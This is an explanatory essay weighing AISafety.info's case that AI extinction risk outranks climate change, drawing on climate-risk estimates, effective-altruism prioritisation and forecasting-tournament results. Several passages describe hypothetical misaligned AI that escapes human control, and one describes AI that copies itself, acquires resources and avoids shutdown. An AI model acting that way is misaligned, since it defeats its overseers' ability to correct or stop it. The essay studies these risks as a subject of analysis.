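# Is Climate Change More Pressing Than AI Risk? The AISafety.info Answer and Its Critics

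## What the AISafety.info answer says

Climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) both appear on lists of dangers to all of humanity. Greenhouse gases from human activity are warming the planet, and people already die in the heatwaves and floods that warming makes worse. The danger from AI lies mostly in the future. Some researchers fear that companies will build systems far more capable than people, and that these systems will be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their designers and users did not intend. They fear that humanity will then lose control of its future or die out. Money and attention are limited, so people who hear this worry often reply that climate change should come first.

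AISafety.info, also called Stampy, is a question-and-answer website meant to address replies of this sort. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started the project. Volunteers write answers and build the software, and small teams of paid editors have expanded the material during three-month fellowships. The site had 280 answers at its soft launch and has since grown to more than 300 articles. One answer is for readers who think climate change or some other catastrophe deserves attention before AI. Its text was not accessible at the time of writing, so the premises below come from the site's other answers.

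AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* limits the site's scope to dangers on the scale of human extinction, while granting that many smaller dangers matter. The site covers future systems able to outsmart people. It leaves aside today's systems and the harm that people do by giving an AI harmful instructions. An earlier version of the page gave ChatGPT as an example of a system outside the scope, but the newer version gives no example. The site aims to inform people about extinction risk and does not advocate any particular policy.

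AISafety.info is already committed to AI safety as a cause. Its editors try to reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general, including their disagreements, but most people in that field joined it because they thought the problem was important. A ranking of AI above climate change therefore needs support from outside the field as well, though the researchers' reasons for joining don't suggest that they are wrong.

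### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would be an example. So would a permanent global tyranny, even if it killed nobody, because people could never get out of it. AISafety.info's *What are existential risks (x-risks)?* takes its wording from the philosopher Toby Ord, who was rephrasing an older definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Scholars still use the older definition, which appears almost word for word in a review by ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), *Extinction of the human species*.

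A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a worldwide scale from which humanity could still recover. A pandemic that killed one person in ten, some 800 million people, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. The distinction can seem callous when so many people would die. It matters a great deal for climate change because warming plainly does harm on a global scale, but it is an open question whether it could do harm that humanity never recovers from, either directly or by making other disasters, such as war, more likely.

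### The premises

AISafety.info has several answers for people who think the real problem is something else. The collection *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?* covers misuse, deepfakes, unemployment, surveillance and bias. The editors grant that each of these concerns is real, and in every answer except the one on deepfakes they then turn to the threat that advanced AI poses to humanity as a whole. On unemployment, for instance, they fear that a superintelligence (an AI that hugely outperforms people in many important domains) able to beat people in the labour market might also be able to kill them all. They come closest to a general ranking in *Isn't the real concern with AI that it's biased?*, where they say they perceive the dangers of superintelligence "to be both imminent and of the greatest importance".

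Climate change also comes up in the bias answer, as an analogy. The editors quote the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who asks whether people should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. They add that humanity can address both present and future problems if it decides to. This argument works well enough against someone who wants to hear only about bias in current systems, but it applies poorly to climate change as a rival cause. Droughts and rising seas share a cause, so cutting emissions helps with both, and the editors can likewise point to research and institutions that serve both fair AI and safe AI. But cutting emissions does nothing to align an AI, and even if humanity may be able to do both, a donor still has to choose where each dollar goes.

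Taken together, the site's answers and those of its allies supply an argument with four premises:

1. Misaligned AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or something equally permanent. This is a forecast.
2. A disaster from which humanity cannot recover is far worse than one from which it can. This is a value judgement.
3. The AI systems in question may arrive within the lifetimes of most people now alive, and safety work has to be ready before they do. This is a forecast too.
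4. Far fewer people work on this problem than on climate change. This is a fact, though the exact numbers are soft.

The answer depends mostly on its forecast about probability. AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety* builds that forecast in steps: AI is advancing fast and may reach human level; human level is not a ceiling, so much smarter systems may follow; those systems may have goals that conflict with ours; and in a conflict they may win. The site's editors also argue that nobody has a working plan for keeping such a system under human control. Each step is only a possibility, so the steps together don't yield a numerical probability. People's estimates of the probability of extinction range from under 1% to over 90%, according to AISafety.info's *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*.

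The editors support their answer with expert opinion. AISafety.info's *Experts are highly concerned* lists heads of AI companies and leading academics who take extinction seriously, and names two prominent AI scientists, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who dismiss it. It also cites a survey of people who specialise in existential risk from AI and in alignment, which AISafety.info's *What is AI safety?* describes as research on getting AI systems to do what we want. The survey is weak evidence, because someone who thought the danger negligible would be unlikely to make a career of studying it. The concern of an academic like Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about the risk, is harder to discount. But AI researchers have no special knowledge of how warming will unfold, which is also needed to compare the two risks.

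AISafety.info's *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* calls disaster "quite plausible, and maybe even probable". It does not argue that extinction is so bad that even a minute chance of it outweighs everything else. Philosophers call the trap in that reasoning Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises an astronomically large reward in exchange for your wallet, and if you simply multiply probabilities by payoffs, you hand it over, however unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise. The article acknowledges in a footnote that if someone had a good reason to think disaster extremely improbable, a Pascalian argument might be the only one left. The site's case therefore depends on the probability of disaster being sizeable.

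AISafety.info's *Does the importance of AI risk depend on caring about the long-term future?* argues that caring about people alive today is enough reason to care about AI risk, since AI threatens them too. That is right, but comparing AI risk with climate change also depends on whether future generations count. If only people now alive count, extinction is about ten times as bad as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of them. If future generations count too, the gap becomes enormous, because extinction also removes everyone who would have lived later. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and ranks world problems, counts those later people in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. This fits longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. A reader who rejects longtermism can still worry about AI, but will need a higher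 probability of AI disaster before ranking it above climate change.

AISafety.info cites surveys that give better than even odds of general AI before 2060. That date now looks late. AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety* says experts think companies may build smarter-than-human AI within a decade, and its *Human-level is not the limit* adds that superintelligence could come shortly after AI reaches human level. Climate change has already arrived, so nearness alone does not make AI more pressing. The better argument is that AI safety work has a stricter deadline. Research, testing and regulation take years, and they would come too late if a system had already escaped human control for good. Climate change has a softer deadline. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so every year of delay adds to the warming, but later efforts still help.

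The evidence for neglect comes mainly from outside the site. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI, far fewer than work on climate change. The direction of that comparison seems right, but the size of the AI field depends on what one counts. In an online discussion headed *PSA*, which opened with the claim that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, one contributor estimated that probably a few hundred people do direct alignment research. 80,000 Hours also argues that neglect is to be expected because future people cannot vote or buy things, but this does not favour AI over climate change, which will also hurt many people who are not born yet.

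The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also has a reply to this kind of objection. *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* argues that a significant part of the world's economy now goes into making AI more capable, whereas investors do not spend tens of billions of dollars on creating superviruses, and private companies do not race to build larger nuclear weapons. This contrast is fair for pandemics and nuclear war but much weaker for climate change, because a large part of the world's economy runs on the fuels that cause the warming.

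### From the larger risk to the next dollar

None of the four premises gives a probability that climate change will end humanity, so all four could be true even if AI is no more likely to do so. AISafety.info comes closest to giving one in a footnote quoting Ord's estimate that the risks from future technologies are roughly 100 times larger than those from existing ones. Ord places climate change in the second group. His estimate is one philosopher's judgement, and it compares whole groups of risks, so it does little to settle how any two individual risks compare.

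Suppose, though, that AI is the likelier of the two to end humanity. It does not yet follow that the next hour or dollar should go to AI. For that step, people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, use a standard formula:

good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

| Factor | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How much good would come from solving the problem completely | Good done per percent of the problem solved |
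| Tractability | How much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve | Percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | How few people and how little money already go to the problem | Percent increase in resources per extra dollar |

"Good" can be lives saved or any other measure, as long as it is the same for every problem. Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle units and leaves good done per dollar. The formula is therefore true by arithmetic, and people can only disagree about its inputs. Looser versions are common. The essay *The Threat of Climate Change Is Exaggerated* explains scale as the number of lives a problem affects and tractability as how easily people can solve it. That is fine for conversation, but "how easily" has no unit, so nobody can multiply by it.

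Neglectedness has a large effect on the result. If one hypothetical field has a budget of $10 million and another has $1 billion, an extra $1 million raises the first budget by 10% and the second by 0.1%. The larger field would need 100 times the scale or 100 times the tractability to rank equally.

For a risk, scale is the probability of the disaster multiplied by how bad it would be, so the forecast about probability and the value judgement about extinction both belong to scale. The head counts belong to neglectedness. Timing affects tractability because it limits how much anyone can finish before the deadline. The largest gap in the argument is that the list has no premise about how much extra work on AI safety would reduce the risk.

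The site's reply about Pascal's mugging addresses how likely disaster is but not how likely any one person is to prevent it. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates why that matters. In the post's story, a stranger wants your wallet and promises in return to avert an outcome, everyone going to hell, that has a 50% chance of happening. You would be foolish to hand it over despite the high chance of disaster, because your wallet is so unlikely to change anything. A small but real chance of preventing disaster can be enough when the stakes are high, but somebody has to estimate that chance.

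A high estimate of the danger can be a reason to think the problem is less tractable. Yudkowsky thinks the chance of survival follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that is flat at the bottom and steep in the middle, and that humanity is on the flat part at the bottom. AISafety.info explains that, on this view, the response to AI is inadequate in so many ways that any single improvement does little good, and the odds start to rise noticeably only after several improvements together. Extinction would then be close to certain, but one more dollar, spent alone, might do little to prevent it. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks ordinary research can gradually reduce it may have a better case for donating.

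Someone can also favor working on AI risk because of what the work can achieve, without believing that AI is the largest risk. In a reply to *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?*, one forum contributor reports no strong view on which existential risk is largest but thinks alignment is, all else equal, the most useful one to work on directly. The contributor's reasons include that the risk is not small in absolute terms and that alignment is a single problem.

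Deciding how people should spend their working hours is also difficult because their skills differ. A battery engineer who donates to AI safety may still do more good by building batteries than by working on AI safety.

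## Could climate change end civilisation?

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chances that various hazards would cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. He put climate change at about 1 in 1,000 and unaligned AI at about 1 in 10. Both figures cover permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction.

Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If he had overstated AI risk and understated climate risk by that much, the chances would be 1 in 30 for AI and 1 in 333 for climate change, and AI would still be about eleven times as likely to end humanity's prospects. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), doubts that anyone can estimate these risks even to the right order of magnitude. If Ord had overstated AI risk and understated climate risk tenfold, both would be 1 in 100. MichaelA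 also points out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. It may include AI that obeys a malicious owner, which AISafety.info leaves out.

80,000 Hours published its own profile of climate change partly because, it says, over half of the world's young people think warming has doomed humanity. Its writer, Benjamin Hilton, put the chance of climate change directly causing extinction at about 1 in 10,000. He guessed that its contribution to other existential risks was at most ten times higher. John Halstead, a researcher who helped set up a fund for climate charities, gave even lower estimates. He wrote a long report in 2022 as research for *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's book on longtermism.

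| Estimate | What it measures | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from climate change within 100 years | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Hilton, direct | Extinction caused by climate change itself | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Hilton, indirect | Climate change's contribution to other existential risks | At most about 1 in 1,000 |
| Halstead, direct | Extinction caused by climate change itself, over all time | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 |
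| Halstead, indirect | Existential catastrophe that climate change helps to bring about, mainly through war | Around 1 in 100,000, and hard to get above 1 in 1,000 |

All three men belong to the effective altruism movement or work close to it, and they draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent researchers would be. The reasoning behind their figures matters more. Ord and Halstead both ask how much carbon people will emit, how much warming it will cause, and how much damage the warming will do.

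### Emissions and warming

Climate scientists describe possible futures with emissions pathways called RCPs, in which a higher number means a stronger greenhouse effect in 2100. Many of the direst predictions assume the worst pathway, RCP8.5. Halstead judged that the world was more likely to follow RCP4.5, a medium-low pathway, because clean technology and climate policy had advanced. He also argued that there is less carbon to burn than researchers once assumed. Some studies estimate that there are 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes in the ground, but estimates of how much companies could extract range from 1 to 3 trillion. Burning all the extractable carbon would most likely warm the planet by 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. Halstead found it hard to see how the world could burn that much, since it would take great advances in coal mining and a dramatic slowdown in clean energy.

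The warming caused by a given amount of carbon depends on climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much temperatures would rise if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Without feedbacks, the rise would be about 1.2°C, but water vapour and clouds make it higher and much harder to estimate. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. "Likely" meant a two-thirds chance, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of a higher value, and much of the existential risk came from that possibility. The IPCC has since narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C and now considers it 95% likely that the true value is below 5°C. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord concludes that the existential risk from climate change has fallen.

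He adds that the two changes differ in kind. Better measurements of climate sensitivity showed that the danger had always been smaller than people feared, while emissions came in below the worst pathway partly because people worked to cut them. The lower emissions are a poor reason to stop working on climate change, because that progress could reverse if the work stopped.

Halstead's warming forecast has held up well. In 2022 he thought current policies would most likely lead to 2.7°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures, with about a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their latest pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also projected 2.8°C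 under current policies, down from 3.1°C the year before. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C under current policies, with 3.4°C at the top of the range.

Halstead's forecast of climate policy has done worse. He expected it to strengthen, citing the large climate bill the US Senate had just passed. Climate Action Tracker now finds that progress has stalled for five years and that the United States is among the countries undoing their policies. Global emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, about the same as in 2024. They have grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, compared with 1.7% between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). This is a long way from RCP8.5, but emissions have yet to fall. Most of these projections also stop at 2100, but on current policies temperatures would keep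 rising after that, and an estimate of existential risk should include this later warming.

### Damage per degree

Economists estimate the damage from warming in two main ways. Some add up its effects on separate parts of the economy, such as farming, and feed the total into a model. Halstead reports that 4°C of warming would, by this method, do about as much harm as losing 5% of the world's output. Others look for a direct statistical link between temperature and total output, and some find losses of around 25%. Halstead thinks the first method is more reliable, because the second method's results vary widely with the choice of model and rest on questionable assumptions.

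Whether warming cuts average income in 2100 by 5% or 25% hardly matters to Halstead's argument. If the average person would otherwise be three times as rich in 2100 as now, a 5% loss would leave them 2.85 times as rich, and a 25% loss 2.25 times. Halstead makes the same argument about food. Warming will damage harvests, but he expects better farming to more than make up for it, so that people eat more on average than they do today, even at 4°C of warming.

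The averages don't show how unevenly the costs may be distributed. Halstead expects them to fall mainly on poor countries at low latitudes, and thinks a significant fraction of poorer countries may end up worse off than they are today. He also concedes that the models omit some direct costs, and indirect ones such as war. Critics add mass migration. These omissions are a serious gap in any argument about collapse, because a model that assumes steady growth and no wars can estimate the economic costs of a hotter but orderly world, but is little help in judging whether the world will stay orderly.

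There is also evidence that each degree of warming does more harm than scientists used to think. Between its 2014 and 2022 assessments, the IPCC lowered the temperatures at which it expects severe impacts, by roughly a degree for some kinds of harm. A climate specialist raised this in reply to Ord's update, and Ord agreed that the climate news might be better described as "mixed" than as simply good. The specialist still expected the lower warming forecasts to outweigh the greater harm per degree, though neither of them calculated the net effect. The specialist also noted that the IPCC's diagram assumes people do not adapt.

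### Direct routes to extinction

Halstead then looked for a way warming alone could kill everyone. The most plausible was a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself until the planet is uninhabitable. In models, this takes at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. The level was about 415 when he wrote, and he thinks there is too little recoverable fossil fuel to reach 3,000. The Earth has also been about 17°C hotter several times without losing all its life. Before the Cretaceous, which began 145 million years ago, rapid climate change coincided with ecological disaster, but Halstead discusses a theory that attributes this to conditions specific to those earlier times.

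A permanent collapse of civilisation is harder to dismiss than extinction. In some models, carbon dioxide levels above 1,200 parts per million change the clouds, adding 8°C of warming within years or decades to the 5°C that would already have occurred. At 13°C of warming, according to Hilton's profile, nobody could work outdoors for most of the year in the tropics, or for about half the year in places that are now temperate. Hilton thinks humanity would survive by moving to cooler regions and building better housing with air conditioning. Halstead finds it plausible that hundreds of millions would die, and the heat would last for millennia. Such a world might never regain an industrial economy, which would be an existential catastrophe even without extinction. Hilton's figure of 1 in 10,000 excludes that outcome. Both men consider it very unlikely, because emissions would have to rise far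 above their present course.

Their case is thinner on ecosystem collapse. Halstead calls the risk minimal. Hilton's profile cites a paper by Kareiva and Carranza, but one reader pointed out that it has only two paragraphs on whether biodiversity loss could be an existential threat.

### *Climate Endgame* and cascading failures

Few researchers who worry about climate catastrophe expect heat alone to cause human extinction. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu, Depledge and colleagues, 2022) argues that scientists have neglected the worst outcomes, and that the IPCC's reports give less space to warming of 3°C and above than its likelihood warrants. The paper gives several reasons for concern. Climate change played a part in past mass extinctions and in the fall of some earlier societies. It could set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics, and it could weaken many countries at once, so that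 an ordinary crisis does more damage than usual. It could also destroy humanity's ability to recover from another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

The most vivid example in "Climate Endgame" is extreme heat. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. By 2070, with fairly high emissions and rapid population growth, that number could rise to about 2 billion, including people in countries with nuclear weapons. This emissions pathway is much worse than the one the world is on, so the figure is more useful as an illustration of how heat could threaten societies than as a forecast.

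Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge have tried to trace how such failures might spread. In 2021 Catherine Richards and colleagues mapped the links that other studies had found between climate change, food shortages and the collapse of societies. They worry more about sudden shocks than about average harvests, because several failed harvests in one year can raise prices, unseat governments and drive people across borders, even if the average for the decade is fine. Also in 2021, S. J. Beard and colleagues at the Centre described a possible "death spiral" in which failing ecosystems and failing institutions make each other worse. In one version, a heatwave in South Asia ruins crops, migration and tension follow, and India or Pakistan launches a nuclear weapon by mistake.

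Halstead has answers to most of this. Between 2004 and 2011, food prices rose by more than any climate-driven increase he has seen predicted, and civilisation did not collapse. Studies of past conflicts find that poverty and weak government have done far more than climate to cause civil wars, and he knows of no evidence that climate change has caused a war between states. The wars he fears most, between the United States and either China or Russia, would probably start because one power was overtaking another, over Taiwan or Ukraine, or because somebody mistook a false alarm for an attack. Warming has little to do with any of these. He thinks it could contribute more to a war between India and either Pakistan or China, but still less than other causes.

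Hilton thought that warming probably accounted for much less than 10% of the risk of nuclear war, and used 1% as an example. With that figure, he got an indirect existential risk below 1 in 100,000, which implies that he put the existential risk from nuclear war itself under about 1 in 1,000. Both inputs are guesses. If each were ten times higher, the result would be 1 in 1,000, which is the ceiling he gives in the profile and a hundredth of Ord's figure for AI.

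More broadly, Halstead replies that this argument would inflate the importance of every other problem too. Badly priced water and Indian nationalism also raise the risk of conflict between India and Pakistan. Sri Lanka's ban on chemical fertiliser was a risk factor as well, but hardly anyone ranks fertiliser policy among the gravest threats to humanity. AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons also have indirect effects, and Halstead expects hazards with larger direct effects to have larger indirect ones. For instance, if terrorists could make pandemic viruses, countries might have to halt trade and travel repeatedly and accept heavy surveillance.

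He is right that any comparison has to count indirect effects on both sides. But his rule of thumb about direct and indirect effects is weak, and so is Hilton's guess that the indirect risk is at most ten times the direct one. Critics of the profile objected that nothing ties the two risks together, and a slow strain on every country could easily have almost no chance of killing everyone by itself but a much larger chance of making other disasters worse. Warming is also unlike a bad fertiliser policy, which a government can repeal within a year. It affects every country together and lasts for centuries.

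On the opposing side, Kemp and colleagues set out a research agenda and Beard and colleagues a framework for assessing the risk, but neither group estimated how likely a cascade is to end in permanent collapse. A map of causal links shows how collapse could happen, but each additional step makes a route less probable, and some links reduce the risk, as when a food crisis pushes governments to cooperate. The cascade research therefore gives good reason to distrust an estimate as low as 1 in 100,000, but much weaker support for one as high as 1 in 10. One researcher from the Cambridge centre, arguing against Halstead, put climate change in roughly the same tier as nuclear war and pandemics, and did not include AI.

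Even a large indirect risk might not be a reason to work on climate change first, because an extra dollar could do more good elsewhere. Halstead argues that someone worried about a war between India and Pakistan would do better to work on relations between the two countries than on emissions. That seems right for a single war, but it is less convincing if warming makes a dozen crises worse at once, because cutting emissions would then help a little with all of them.

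### How long the tipping points take

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in the climate system keeps going by itself. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (David Armstrong McKay, Arie Staal, Jesse Abrams and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence on where these thresholds lie and how long each change would take once started, and gives wide ranges for both.

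| System | Warming at the threshold | Time to play out |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8 to 3) | 10,000 years (1,000 to 15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1 to 3) | 2,000 years (500 to 13,000) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2 to 6) | 100 years (50 to 200) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C (1.4 to 8) | 50 years (15 to 300) |

Melting ice sheets are the slowest of these dangers. Halstead's most likely figure for sea-level rise on current policies is 75 centimetres this century and 10 metres over 10,000 years, though he also considers a collapse in West Antarctica that adds 5 metres in a single century. Chris Stokes, Jonathan Bamber, Andrea Dutton and colleagues (2025), in *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, concluded that even the present level of warming, if it lasts, will probably raise the sea by several metres over the coming centuries.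 That would flood many of the world's great cities, but people would have generations to move them, so melting ice is unlikely to end civilisation.

A collapse of the Atlantic circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, could do more harm within a lifetime. It would cool and dry the lands around the North Atlantic and probably weaken the monsoons on which farmers in India and West Africa depend. Failed harvests in several regions at once are the kind of shock the Cambridge researchers worry about. Halstead reports model estimates of a 1 to 5% chance of collapse for 4°C of warming, and thinks they are probably too low.

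*Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Jonathan Baker, Michael Bell, Laura Jackson and colleagues, 2025) found that winds over the Southern Ocean kept a weakened Atlantic circulation going in all 34 climate models tested, which makes a complete collapse this century unlikely. *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections* (Sybren Drijfhout, Joran Angevaare, Jennifer Mecking and colleagues, 2025) found that the deep northern part of the circulation shut down after 2100 in every model run on a high-emissions pathway, and in some models on lower-emissions pathways. In each case the process began around the middle of this century, when surface water in the far north stopped mixing with the deep ocean.

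The threshold for the Amazon now looks lower than the one in the table, at least while people keep felling the forest. Climate Action Tracker warns that 1.5°C of warming combined with deforestation could be enough to turn much of it into something like savannah. Deforestation in Brazil's part of the Amazon fell by 31% in 2024, so a few governments have some control over this danger.

These changes start long before they finish, so climate change has a stricter deadline than its slow pace suggests. Long-term warming will probably pass 1.5°C around 2030, and UNEP warned in September 2026 that exceeding that limit raises the risk of triggering all four changes in the table, as Xinhua's *UNEP urges sustained action to cap global warming, avert climate breakdown* (2026) reports. People alive today may therefore commit their descendants to irreversible losses, much as AISafety.info fears they will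 with AI. The deadline is still less strict than the one for AI, because how many of these systems tip depends on how far temperatures overshoot 1.5°C and for how long. In UNEP's lowest remaining path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and then falls, so cutting emissions after 2030 could still prevent the loss of an ice sheet.

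## AI, nuclear war and pandemics in one forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people can make better predictions, sought estimates of the gravest risks from a more varied group than Ord, Hilton and Halstead. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 forecasters. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 89 were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions such as who will win an election. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. The experts were volunteers rather than a representative sample, and about 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

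Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Forecasters first gave estimates alone. Superforecasters then conferred with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, before the institute mixed the two groups into joint teams. Finally, forecasters saw the other teams' conclusions and could revise their estimates. Teammates voted on whose explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash. Accuracy on distant questions was harder to reward because few of the forecasters will be alive in 2100, so the institute offered rewards for predicting what other forecasters would say. It also asked for each person's own belief, with no reward attached, and its headline figures mostly come from those answers.

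In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The extinction forecasts therefore include outcomes in which a few villages survive, and exclude a permanent dictatorship over billions of people. The table combines median forecasts from Williams, from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?* (2023) and from its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). In each of the first three rows, the experts are specialists in that row's hazard.

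| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 6% |

The AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, and the biorisk specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 3%. AISafety.info quotes the AI figures, rounding the superforecasters' to 2% and 0.4%.

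Both groups gave AI the highest chance of causing extinction. But the superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, so their ranking of the two risks depends on how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe of that size. If a catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of 8 billion people and extinction kills all of them, their probabilities imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI and 37 million from nuclear war. If future generations count as well, extinction dominates the total, and AI comes out about five times as bad as nuclear war.

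Climate change is missing from the table because the institute did not ask about it as a cause of extinction. Its climate questions covered matters such as global temperature and the price of clean technology. The superforecasters' extinction figures for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural hazards add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% for any cause. The remainder is not an estimate for climate change, because medians from separate questions need not add up to the median for the total, and the remainder would also include other dangers. The tournament can therefore help rank AI against nuclear war and pandemics, but not against climate change.

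### Why the two groups stayed apart

Sceptical teams argued that killing nearly 8 billion people would be extremely hard, that AI might need new breakthroughs to become powerful enough, and that people would refuse to put it in charge of critical systems. Worried teams replied that people would hand over control because it was efficient, and that an AI able to improve itself might find methods nobody had thought of.

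After four months, the groups' forecasts were only slightly closer. The AI specialists' median forecast for extinction by 2100 had fallen from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger isn't sure that persuasion caused even this change, because AI safety was also getting more attention in the news.

The tournament's format may have been partly to blame. In some exchanges, an expert cited Ord's book and a superforecaster answered that it was only one philosopher's opinion. One participant recalled a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, and waits of more than a week for feedback. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

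Better conditions for discussion did little to narrow the disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would discover an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

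Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because no one could soon prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The two sides of the follow-up study also had different starting points: sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theories with many steps, while worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. A few more months of discussion would probably not settle which starting point is the better guide to AI.

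### Does slow progress explain the low estimates?

AISafety.info's simpler explanation for the superforecasters' low figures is that they did not expect AI to transform the world soon. They gave only a 3.75% chance that transformative AI, defined as economic growth of at least 15% in a single year, would arrive by 2070.

In its final survey, the institute asked people to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The specialists' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the supposition and six times with it. Expecting AGI to arrive late therefore explains much of why the superforecasters' estimate was so low, but less of why it was lower than the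 specialists'. When the institute asked about 15% growth instead of AGI, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 3% for specialists. Only 23 specialists answered, so these ratios are rough, but the specialists' median was higher under both suppositions.

The follow-up study showed even more clearly that the two groups agreed about AI's progress but not about its danger. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge loss of population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Many of the sceptics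 therefore saw a serious danger but thought it was probably centuries away.

### How the forecasts have scored, and when AI may arrive

The tournament's forecasters did underestimate AI. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, researchers at the institute scored their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

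Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

The results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' AI timelines, but they provide little evidence about whether the experts are also right about the chance that advanced AI would kill everyone. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. Forecasters who scored well also did not differ consistently from those who scored badly in how likely they thought extinction was.

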